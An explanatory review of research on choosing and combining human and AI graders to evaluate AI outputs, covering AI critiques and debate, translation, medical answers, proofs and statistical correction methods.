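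McAleese and colleagues tried this with answers that a first grader had called "flawless". Second graders working without help rated 6 per cent of these answers poorly. When graders saw a critique from CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults, they said in 24 per cent of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. These figures overstate the benefit because the researchers showed graders only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. CriticGPT also invented more bugs than human reviewers did, although people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

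Critiques may add less than they seem to if graders can already see a worked answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave college graduates mathematics exam questions that were too hard for most of them. The graduates got 43.8 per cent right working alone, 68.8 per cent after seeing two solutions from a stronger AI model, and 70.3 per cent when they also saw the model's critiques of those solutions. The critiques added one more correct answer in every 64, which could easily be chance.

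In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's help were useful to online workers checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, workers were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent when shown only its search results and quotations from web pages. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's own verdict, which the workers didn't see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong.

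When workers saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well, they were right on 86 per cent of the sentences it had judged correctly. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers on the sentences it had misjudged, so the extra help brought no significant overall gain. Pooling workers' answers added to the benefit of evidence. In a later round on the same 280 sentences, workers who saw only the evidence were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 84.5 per cent of the time by majority vote.

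As the workers gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 per cent in the first round to 82.7 per cent in the last. By then the evidence no longer improved their verdicts, and showing them the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made their verdicts worse. Practice must have removed some of the original errors, so an evaluator should retest any aid as her graders improve.

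### Critiques that mislead

Evidence can mislead graders when it accompanies a wrong verdict. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions with and without a language model's advice. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a citation that the physician thought supported the advice raised the chance of accepting it from 34 to 77 per cent. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, such a citation cut the chance of resisting the advice from 92 to 35 per cent.

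If the citations themselves caused these differences, showing a supporting citation increases the number of correct answers only when the model is right in more than 57 per cent of the cases where exactly one of the physician and the model is right. In these cases, the citation gains 43 correct answers for every 100 in which the model is right and loses 57 for every 100 in which the physician is right.

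Explanations don't always involve this trade-off. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. They overcame 27.5 per cent of its mistakes when they saw only its answers, and 47.5 per cent when they also saw explanations written by a language model. With explanations, they also accepted more of the model's correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent. LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a short text, so readers can check an explanation against that text. A nurse would need a reliable source to check a claim about an unfamiliar drug interaction.

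Graders could also be shown arguments for both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the correct claim 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Judges did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one claim. A weighted vote after the debate raised groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

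These gains look larger than they are, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and random guessing would have been right half the time. In a study by Jain and colleagues, showing workers opposing arguments about a sentence's accuracy neither helped nor hurt them.

Giving every grader the same critique can also make their errors less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one conference paper can't establish a general effect, but an evaluator who saw the four similar scores could easily mistake the critique's influence for independent agreement.

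She can reduce this risk by collecting each grader's verdict before showing the critique, then asking for a second verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to commit to a decision first. Changes between the two verdicts show which faults graders could recognise only with help.

A critic's failure to object also doesn't prove that an answer is sound. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI system for solving open mathematical problems, an AI critic accepted a proof that human referees rejected for relying on an unsupported technical claim. When the researchers gave the proof to another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, it identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified how much was missing only after seeing a human's solution.

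## Which errors in AI outputs have only specialists caught?

To show that only specialists catch a certain kind of error, researchers need both specialists and a panel of less qualified people to grade the same outputs. Translation researchers have come closest to doing this. Most studies of AI-written proofs and medical answers have used only highly trained graders, so nobody knows how many of the same errors less qualified people would have caught.

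### Crowds and crude translations

In 2009, machine translations were still so rough that untrained people could rank them almost as well as experts. For *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers a total of $9.75 to rank German-to-English translations by 11 systems. Five workers ranked each set, and those who couldn't read German could compare the translations with a professional translation.

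Callison-Burch then checked how often two rankings agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. By chance, they would agree a third of the time. One worker agreed with an expert 41 per cent of the time, and the combined ranking of five workers did so 53 per cent of the time. When he gave reliable workers more weight, the five agreed with an expert 58 per cent of the time, as often as two experts agreed with each other. Judging workers' reliability by their agreement with other workers worked as well as comparing their first ten judgments with the experts'.

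The experts in this study were professional developers of translation systems, not professional translators, and the figure for agreement between them came from only 56 comparisons. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested older systems, and that their findings might not apply to better ones. Although anyone can reject a garbled sentence, it may take a translator to notice that a fluent one has the wrong meaning.

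### Professionals reverse the crowd's ranking

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) examined translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Professional translators read whole documents and marked at most five errors in each passage. A separate group of professionals and a group of crowdworkers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. Because these two groups used the same scale, their scores show how much the choice of graders matters.

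The table gives their scores for four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations.

| Translation | Crowdworkers' score | Crowdworkers' rank | Professionals' score | Professionals' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 5.09 | 2nd | 4.34 | 1st |
| Second human translation | 5.03 | 7th | 4.29 | 2nd |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 | 5th | 4.03 | 3rd |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 | 1st | 3.98 | 7th |

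The crowdworkers ranked a machine's translation first, but the professionals ranked that machine seventh. The professionals put both human translations ahead of all the machine ones, without being told which were human. WMT's official graders for these languages were also crowdworkers, and they compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original. They scored nine translations and ranked the only human one last.

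The two groups were closer on translations from English to German, where both ranked the same two human translations highest. Professionals ranked a third human translation, in which linguists had deliberately moved away from the original wording, third and ahead of every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

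Hiring more crowdworkers would probably not have changed the Chinese-to-English result. Each system's score was an average over 2,000 passages, so if single ratings vary by about one point, chance would typically shift the gap between two systems by only 0.03 points. The crowdworkers put THUNLP 0.08 points above the second human translation, while the professionals put it 0.31 points below. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have shared a preference or overlooked the same kinds of errors.

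Ratings from professionals also need to be pooled. Six professionals marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, and the strictest gave 1.8 times as many penalty points per passage as the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking the systems reliably would take about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

### Newer translations and slower graders

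By 2024, the best systems were about as good as a human translator on some texts, and much of the difference between graders seems to have come from how long they spent checking the translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of graders on English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024. One group, the bilingual staff, were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a translation degree or experience as translators.

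| Graders | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Serious errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's own annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Bilingual staff | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The first two groups followed almost the same procedure, yet the staff marked five times as many errors. The staff also marked nearly as many serious errors as the professionals, but similar counts don't mean that the staff and the professionals marked the same errors or that the errors were real. The professionals used a more detailed marking scheme, which may explain some of the difference in the number of smaller errors.

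The slower graders could tell the translations apart much better. WMT's annotators could not reliably separate seven of the eight, while the staff sorted them into six distinct levels and the professionals into seven. But the professionals no longer clearly preferred the human translation. They scored it highest overall by less than a tenth of a point out of 100, but it ranked third when the researchers counted errors.

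A second study from the same company, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), checked whether graders marked the same errors. The researchers collected 600 English-to-Russian translations, mostly by language models, and had three professional translators mark the errors in each one. They used the marks from two of the professionals as the reference and scored the third professional, the bilingual staff, WMT's annotators and several AI graders against it.

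| Grader | Serious errors found | Better of two translations chosen | Cost of grading 10,000 passages once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third professional translator | 65% | 75% | $48,920 |
| Bilingual staff, seeing two translations together | 56% | 68% | $6,500 |
| Bilingual staff, seeing one translation at a time | 50% | 65% | $6,865 |
| WMT annotator | 27% | 43% | not given |
| Three AI models, with their reports merged | 82% | 69% | $1,720 |

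(WMT's annotators probably chose correctly less than half the time because they marked so few errors that many pairs ended in a tie.)

The third professional missed about one in three of the errors that a colleague had called serious. Some of the colleague's marks may have been wrong, and the study had no other way to check them. So an error that a staff member missed did not necessarily take a specialist to catch. The professionals also typically spent 14 minutes on each passage and the staff 5, so the professionals' advantage came from time as well as training.

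Seven bilingual staff would cost slightly less than one translator at these prices. If they missed errors independently, two of them would together find about 80 per cent of the serious errors. Popov and colleagues didn't test this, and shared blind spots could make the real figure much lower. If the staff could recognise only 60 per cent of these errors, no number of them would match the 65 per cent the translator found. Pooling their marks would also add up their doubtful ones, but the staff were no worse than the professionals here. A reference mark confirmed 47 per cent of the errors a staff member flagged and 44 per cent of those the third professional flagged.

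Showing the staff two translations of the same passage together also improved their grading, without the expense of hiring translators. They found 56 per cent of serious errors instead of 50, and took slightly less time.

The merged AI reports matched the professionals' marks best, although a professional was better at choosing between two translations. Popov and colleagues designed this AI grader themselves, and most of the researchers on both studies work for Yandex, whose translation system was among those graded, so an independent test would be more convincing. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports that models sometimes agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. But it cautions against replacing human graders on that basis, because agreement among them was so low, particularly on detailed error marking and on languages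 with little available data.

### Style and authorship

Readers who can't check a translation's meaning can still notice that it reads badly. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) describes a study in which two groups compared human translations of literary paragraphs with Google Translate's versions. One group was professional literary translators who knew both languages. The other was people who worked with English, such as creative writers and copy editors, and they judged the English alone. Both groups strongly preferred the human translations.

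An evaluator who only wanted to know which version was better could therefore have hired either group. The translators could also explain what had gone wrong, mainly overly literal wording and sentences that didn't fit together as a passage. Newer systems write more fluently, so people who see only the English may now have less evidence to judge by.

The disagreement between trained writers and general readers about AI-written fiction in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment was largely about taste, so we can't say that one group caught an error that the other missed. Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a question of fact, and some people are very good at answering it. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often used AI tools for writing judged 300 articles,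 and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

Readers who seldom used such tools did poorly. If most of them were guessing, adding more of them would not have helped. The five had no special training in spotting AI text, so an evaluator who relied on credentials could easily have overlooked them.

### Emotional support

In the study of empathic conversations, crowdworkers often saw support in replies that communication experts found dismissive. *What Users Cannot See*, by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), examines a different fault, which they call endorsement. A reply endorses when it agrees with a distressed person's view of what caused a problem or who is to blame, or heightens the person's emotion. For example, it might agree that a friend who cancelled dinner no longer cares. Such a reply can sound calm and kind while making the person more certain of a harmful interpretation.

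The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist and without a role. Two AI graders found more endorsement in the friend's replies than in the therapist's. But when 94 American adults rated a sample of 90 replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the friend's and therapist's average scores were almost equal, at 2.87 and 2.78.

Two clinically trained raters independently graded 60 of these replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority vote of about three laypeople identified 18 of the 30 (60 per cent). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42 and 75 per cent. The lay vote identified 86 per cent of the replies that both clinical raters judged comforting.

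A larger lay panel might have caught many more instances of endorsement. Laypeople hardly agreed about endorsement, so a vote of three would have contained a lot of random error. If laypeople err independently and all instances are equally easy to spot, the published results imply that one layperson notices about 57 per cent of the instances and wrongly reports endorsement in about 24 per cent of the other cases. Under the same assumptions, a panel of 31 that needed 13 votes to flag a reply would catch about 97 per cent of the instances and raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of the other cases.

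Real instances surely vary in how hard they are to spot, and some may have been missed by nearly everyone. With only three laypeople per reply, it is hard to tell those from instances that most people would have caught. The title's claim that users "cannot see" endorsement is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

The clinical raters also had trouble agreeing on the strength of a reply's endorsement, with a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort. The laypeople's average score matched the clinical raters' average about as well, with a kappa of 0.41, though averages are easier to match than single ratings.

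Endorsement is not always a mistake either. Chi and colleagues point out that it can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. They didn't measure whether endorsement worsened anyone's distress, and the laypeople were judging replies to strangers' posts rather than seeking help themselves. Evaluators who want to monitor endorsement should ask graders about it directly, because the helpfulness ratings didn't reveal it.

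### Medical answers and code

Doctors agree much more on whether a medical answer is correct than on whether it warns the patient properly. For *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded 300 answers to 100 real patients' questions. Other physicians had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 the rest. Three physicians graded each answer, as a whole and sentence by sentence.

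| Question about the answer | Agreement (kappa) on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a grader can check a fact by reading one sentence but can't tell from one sentence whether a warning is missing. Agreement on risks also fell to 0.27 under another way of combining the sentence grades, so they don't conclude that grading by sentence helps with risks. The lamotrigine answer gives the wrong dose and leaves out the warning about valproate. Three physicians might agree about the dose but not about whether the answer needed a warning.

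High agreement on correctness isn't evidence that the physicians would catch a rare error. This study's version of kappa assumes that guessing graders would use each verdict equally often. So if nearly all the sentences were correct, physicians who approved everything would agree almost perfectly and miss every error.

To save money, the researchers also tried grading only three sentences per answer instead of six. The ratings were similar, and the work took about half as long. This is sensible for comparing models, but if one of an answer's six sentences is dangerous, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

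The study didn't include nurses, medical students or laypeople, so it can't show which errors require a physician. The physicians came from fields such as pathology, radiology and surgery, but the questions were mostly about general primary care, so not all of the physicians were specialists in the questions' subjects.

The evidence on code has a similar gap. The experienced Python programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study missed bugs that language models caught, partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved. Programmers who had worked on those libraries might have done better, but the researchers didn't report that comparison. Adding more reviewers with the same background as those in the study would mainly have helped catch the bugs they missed because they were rushing.

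### Proofs

A mathematical answer can be right even if the argument for it is wrong. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade AI models' full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All but one model scored below 5 per cent, though leading models were already doing well in competitions that check only the final number. Laypeople with an answer key could have graded those competitions, but would have had little chance of finding a false step in an olympiad proof.

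Later studies have tried to make expert grading more reliable. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 graders with doctoral-level training, who graded only proofs from fields in which they had published. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The grading took more than 1,000 hours. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40 per cent of the solutions on a scale from 0 to 7 and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

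These precautions are reasonable because mathematicians don't always agree on what is wrong with a proof. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level problems, several mathematicians independently graded 43 questions. They agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent of the time on whether the reasoning contained incorrect logic. Two people who answered a yes-or-no question at random, saying yes at the same rate as each other, would agree at least half the time.

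Some of the disagreements came from gaps in the mathematicians' own knowledge. A second grader sometimes marked a sound solution wrong because he didn't know that a result the model had cited exists and applies. An evaluator could prevent many such errors by requiring the model to give a source for every theorem it cites. A moderately qualified grader could then look up the sources.

An automatic grader may agree with experts on average and still miss important errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared experts' scores with an AI grader's on 840 solutions by 14 models. The average scores correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. However, the AI grader sometimes overlooked high-level logical errors in individual solutions or penalised correct but unconventional proofs. Such mistakes can cancel out in a model's average. The researchers therefore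 recommend supplementing the AI grader with human checks when individual grades have to be accurate.

None of these studies included a panel of less qualified people. The closest evidence is GPQA, where skilled non-experts with web access did only slightly better than guessing on difficult science questions. If research-level proofs are at least as hard to check, a pool of such graders would probably miss the errors in logic.

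Experts also make mistakes when they write problems and reference answers, and a faulty reference answer misleads every grader on a panel. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

### AI-written research

New research has no answer key, so an evaluator may have to ask the people who know the question best. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

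An author who has spent months on a question knows things that a reader of the finished paper may not, such as which experiments would be convincing and which explanations have already failed. But authors can be too attached to their own approach, and two cases are too few to show how often that happens. Asking other researchers in the field to judge the same results, without knowing who produced them, would show whether any specialist could see the faults or only the authors could.

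## Which panel suits which AI output?

Few studies of AI-written proofs, code or clinical answers compare specialists with a cheaper panel, so evaluators often have to make that comparison themselves. They can start with rough guesses about each group's price and skill, then replace them with measurements.

### Three specialists or twelve cheaper graders

Suppose graders score AI answers out of 10, and the evaluator can spend 12 units of money per answer. A specialist costs 4 units and gives scores with a variance of 0.5. A moderately qualified grader costs 1 unit and gives scores with a variance of 1. The cheaper graders share a bias of $b$ points, the specialists have no shared bias, and all remaining errors are independent.

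The money buys three specialists or twelve of the cheaper graders. The expected squared errors of their average scores are

$$\frac{0.5}{3}=0.167\qquad\text{and}\qquad b^2+\frac{1}{12}=b^2+0.083.$$

If $b$ is zero, the twelve are twice as good by this measure, but the specialists are better once $b$ exceeds about 0.29 points. Without reference answers, an evaluator would probably never notice a shared leniency of that size on a ten-point scale.

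The threshold depends on the specialists' price.

| Price of a specialist | Specialists hired for 12 units | Their expected squared error | Specialists win if $b$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 6 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 4 units | 3 | 0.167 | 0.29 |
| 6 units | 2 | 0.250 | 0.41 |
| 12 units | 1 | 0.500 | 0.65 |

In general, if a specialist costs $c$ times as much as a cheaper grader and the budget would buy $B$ cheaper graders, the specialists win when

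$$b^2>\frac{c\,\sigma_E^2-\sigma_G^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ are the variances of the specialists' and the cheaper graders' scores. Because $B$ is in the denominator, a larger budget favours specialists. With 48 units and specialists at 4 units each, the threshold falls from 0.29 to 0.14.

An evaluator can subtract a constant bias, so $b$ should be the typical size of the shared error that remains. Specialists may share errors too. If theirs are typically 0.2 points, the specialists are the better choice at the original price only if the cheaper graders' shared errors typically exceed 0.35 points.

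This calculation assumes the evaluator needs a good score for each answer. If she only wants to know which of two models is better overall, she may not need a panel for every answer. Li and colleagues cite a result that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons and with a large enough budget, it is better to collect verdicts on new items than repeat verdicts on old ones. However, spreading verdicts over more items doesn't remove a bias that the graders share.

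### Running a pilot

To estimate $b$, the evaluator can have both panels grade the same answers, whose correct verdicts she already knows. Using the same answers makes the comparison much more precise, because neither panel can draw an easier batch. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured a similar effect in six collections of human-scored translations. Comparing two translation systems on different passages instead of the same ones raised the variance of the estimated difference by between 16 and 181 per cent on average. If panels of graders behave similarly, a pilot that gave them different answers would need up to 2.8 times as many answers to be equally precise.

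The "known" verdicts need checking as well. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) estimates that expert reviewers disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the answers in the public set of the test it describes. The figure was about 18 per cent for a subset on biology, chemistry and health, and 25 per cent when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count. An evaluator should therefore have at least two specialists from outside the panels confirm each verdict, and drop any answer they can't settle. She can also plant faults herself so that she knows exactly what is wrong, although planted faults may be easier to spot than a model's own.

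Each grader should work alone. The evaluator then separately measures accuracy on faulty answers and on sound ones. She also measures the correlation between graders' errors within each panel and the cost per usable verdict. If six specialists take part, she can also form all twenty panels of three and score their pooled verdicts, which shows the effect of shared errors without any formula.

Pilots can be expensive. At the prices in the lamotrigine example, having three neurologists and twelve cheaper graders mark 200 answers would cost $240,000, which makes sense only for a developer with many thousands of answers to grade. But real prices may be far lower. Bologna and colleagues used a freelance website to hire physicians for $25 an hour, who took about four minutes to grade a whole answer. At that rate, verdicts from three physicians on 200 answers would cost about $1,000. The researchers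 chose these physicians partly through two pilot rounds, in which anyone who disagreed strongly with the others had to explain why.

The evaluator should look at the hardest answers separately. In an invented pilot of 200 answers, 40 involve an exception to a standard rule.

| Panel | Straightforward answers judged correctly, of 160 | Exceptions judged correctly, of 40 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
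| Three specialists | 152 | 32 | 92% |
| Twelve cheaper graders | 158 | 18 | 88% |

The overall gap is only four points, but on the exceptions it is 35 points. The evaluator could use the cheaper panel for straightforward answers and specialists for the rest. She has to decide which answers count as hard before she sees the results, because picking the ones the cheaper panel got wrong would guarantee that panel a low score. With only forty answers, the specialists' 80 per cent also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

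Pilot results can go out of date. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on executives' decisions, warns that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. It adds that including newer models is impractical without repeating the whole study, because the organisation loses access to the original experts. An evaluator who expects to test next year's models should keep some of the pilot answers for each new group of graders to mark.

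### Sending some answers to specialists

A common compromise is to have the cheaper panel grade every answer and send specialists only those its members disagree on. Such disagreement is a useful sign that an answer is hard to grade. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), a crowd and six experts classified ultrasound clips by their B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lung. Clips that divided the crowd tended to divide the experts too, and the two groups' levels of agreement had a correlation of 0.70.

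Seventy-five per cent of the clips on which the crowd disagreed with the experts' consensus were in one category, those with separate streaks. An evaluator who found such a pattern could send the whole category to experts, whether or not the crowd was divided. She would want several experts to judge each clip, because individual experts also departed from the consensus most often in this category.

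Routing only disputed answers misses every error on which the panel agrees. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how many errors that can be. Three small language models judged short factual claims, half of which the researchers had made false by changing a number. The models then rechecked some of the claims using a trusted reference.

| Claims rechecked against a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims rechecked, of 300 |
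|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the models disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| Those the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Rechecking only the disputed claims left 20.1 per cent of false claims accepted, because all three models had accepted them. Rechecking the accepted claims took about as much work and removed every false one, but it couldn't restore true claims that the majority had rejected. The better choice depends on whether accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

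The scores were perfect because the references were very good and directly contradicted the altered numbers. When a simple search program had to find the evidence for scientific claims, rechecking still cut the share of false claims accepted from 21.1 per cent to about 2, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5 per cent to about 30. People might use references better than small models do, but if they all make the same error, they won't reveal it by disagreeing either.

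Having specialists recheck every accepted answer is expensive when most answers pass, so the evaluator can send them the disputed answers and a random sample of the accepted ones. Suppose the cheaper panel disagrees on 300 of 1,000 answers and agrees that the other 700 are sound. Specialists find 60 faults in the 300 disputed answers and 3 in a random sample of 100 accepted ones. That suggests about 21 faults among the 700 and 81 in the whole batch, though the true number among the 700 could plausibly be between about 5 and 60.

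The sample measures shared error but removes little of it, because about 18 faulty answers would still be among the 600 that no specialist read. Even if the specialists had found no faults in their 100, as many as 3 per cent of the agreed answers could plausibly be faulty. The specialists also shouldn't know which answers the cheaper panel agreed on, because they may read those less carefully.

Errors found in the sample can show what to look for in the rest. On the items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the errors were sentence pairs wrongly labelled contradictory, although contradictions made up only 16.5 per cent of the reference labels. An evaluator who noticed this could send every "contradiction" verdict to a specialist.

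If the cheap grader is a language model, low confidence can replace a split vote as the signal that an output needs a stronger judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a sample of human verdicts to guarantee a limit on how often a model's accepted verdicts disagree with people's. This limit doesn't protect against mistakes that people and the model share.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expert ones

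An evaluator who needs to know only how good a model is on average, not which answers are faulty, can use specialists to correct the cheaper panel's average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach for machine predictions in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), building on a method from survey sampling. It works equally well for scores from people.

The cheaper graders score $N$ items. On another $n$ items, drawn at random from the same source, the evaluator collects both a cheap score $f$ and an expert score $Y$. She takes the average cheap score and subtracts the average amount by which cheap scores exceed expert ones:

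$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-Y_j).$$

The variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the cheap scores and $\sigma_{f-Y}^2$ that of the differences between cheap and expert scores. Cheap scores are plentiful, so the first term is small. The second is small if the cheap graders miss by a similar amount each time, even if that amount is large.

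Suppose cheaper graders estimate the percentage of sound citations in each of 5,000 AI-written reports, and their estimates average 81. Experts and cheaper graders both check another 200 reports, on which the cheaper graders' estimates are 6 points too high on average. Subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected average of 75. If the experts' scores and the cheaper graders' scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 10, the three ways of estimating the average compare as follows.

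| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scores alone | 81 | ±0.6, but around a biased figure |
| 200 expert scores alone | about 75 | ±2.8 |
| Cheap scores with the expert correction | 75 | ±1.5 |

Experts working alone would have had to check about 690 reports to get a margin of 1.5 points.

Cheap scores used alone look the most precise but are the most misleading. When Gao and colleagues compared translation systems using only one language model's scores, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. However, their simulations show that a standard significance test can give too many false positives when there are few expert scores.

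If the cheap scores are poor enough, the correction is noisier than the experts' own average. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the cheap scores an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero when they are uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited cheap scores, the method makes each expert score worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert scores, where $\rho$ is here the correlation between cheap and expert scores across items. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 expert scores worth 133, and one of 0.7 makes them worth 196.

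In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this gain for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly sampled items. If graders' verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. No unbiased method can then cut the number of expert verdicts needed for the same precision by more than half, however many grader verdicts it uses.

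Graders who are no more accurate than the model they judge make at least as many mistakes as there are faults to find. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a cheaper panel judges 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly, the panel makes 100 mistakes while looking for 100 wrong answers.

| How the panel makes its 100 mistakes | $\rho^2$ | 100 expert verdicts become worth |
|---|---|---|
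| It passes every answer, including all 100 faulty ones | no correlation | 100 |
| It passes 50 faulty answers and fails 50 sound ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| It catches all 100 faulty answers but fails 100 sound ones | 0.44 | 180 |

All three panels are 90 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many expert verdicts each can save. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts from language models, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues point out that this twofold limit also applies to crowdworkers.

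Cheaper graders can save more expert work when judging an answer is easier than producing it. If they make a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit on that saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. They can therefore save more on a summary they can compare with its source than on a proof they can barely follow.

Price determines how many expert scores to buy. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), the best share depends on the price ratio and on how far cheap scores fall from expert ones. For the version in which experts score a random share $p$ of the items, the best value is

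$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_E}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}},$$

where $c_G$ and $c_E$ are the prices of a cheap and an expert score, $M$ is the average squared difference between them, and $V$ is the variance of expert scores. If the formula gives more than 1, the evaluator should use experts alone.

Suppose $M$ is a fifth of $V$. If an expert costs four times as much as a cheaper grader, as in the lamotrigine example, the expert should score one item in four. The mixture then costs only 20 per cent less than experts alone for the same precision. If the expert costs 100 times as much, the expert should score one item in twenty, and the saving is 71 per cent. Mixing therefore saves much more when the cheaper grader is a language model than when the cheaper grader is a nurse.

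*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels a study needs and warns that people who treat predictions as correct answers will collect too few.

Cheap verdicts from a model help less when nearly every answer is good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that model verdicts, once corrected for the model's errors, have their greatest advantage over human verdicts when about half the outputs are good. A corrected average also can't identify the one dangerous answer in a batch.

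### A panel for each kind of output

The table gives starting points for a pilot. "Direct" means that researchers compared the relevant kinds of grader on that kind of task.

| Output or question | Panel to try first | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and tone | Many randomly chosen members of the intended audience | Their reactions are what the evaluator wants to measure | Follows from the definition, with some direct evidence on empathy |
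| Facts that can be looked up | Five to eight moderately qualified graders with good sources, plus a specialist for disputed answers and a sample of agreed ones | Sources can supply knowledge the graders lack, and pooling removes careless mistakes | Direct for news stories and short claims, though the results are mixed |
| Long checkable work, such as translations, code and cited reports | A few trained graders with ample time who mark each part, plus a specialist who regrades a sample | Bilingual staff who took their time found most of the serious errors that professional translators found | Direct for translation, inference for code and reports |
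| Proofs and research claims | At least two specialists in the exact field, with cheaper graders to look up cited results | Skilled non-experts with web access barely beat guessing on hard science questions | Inference |
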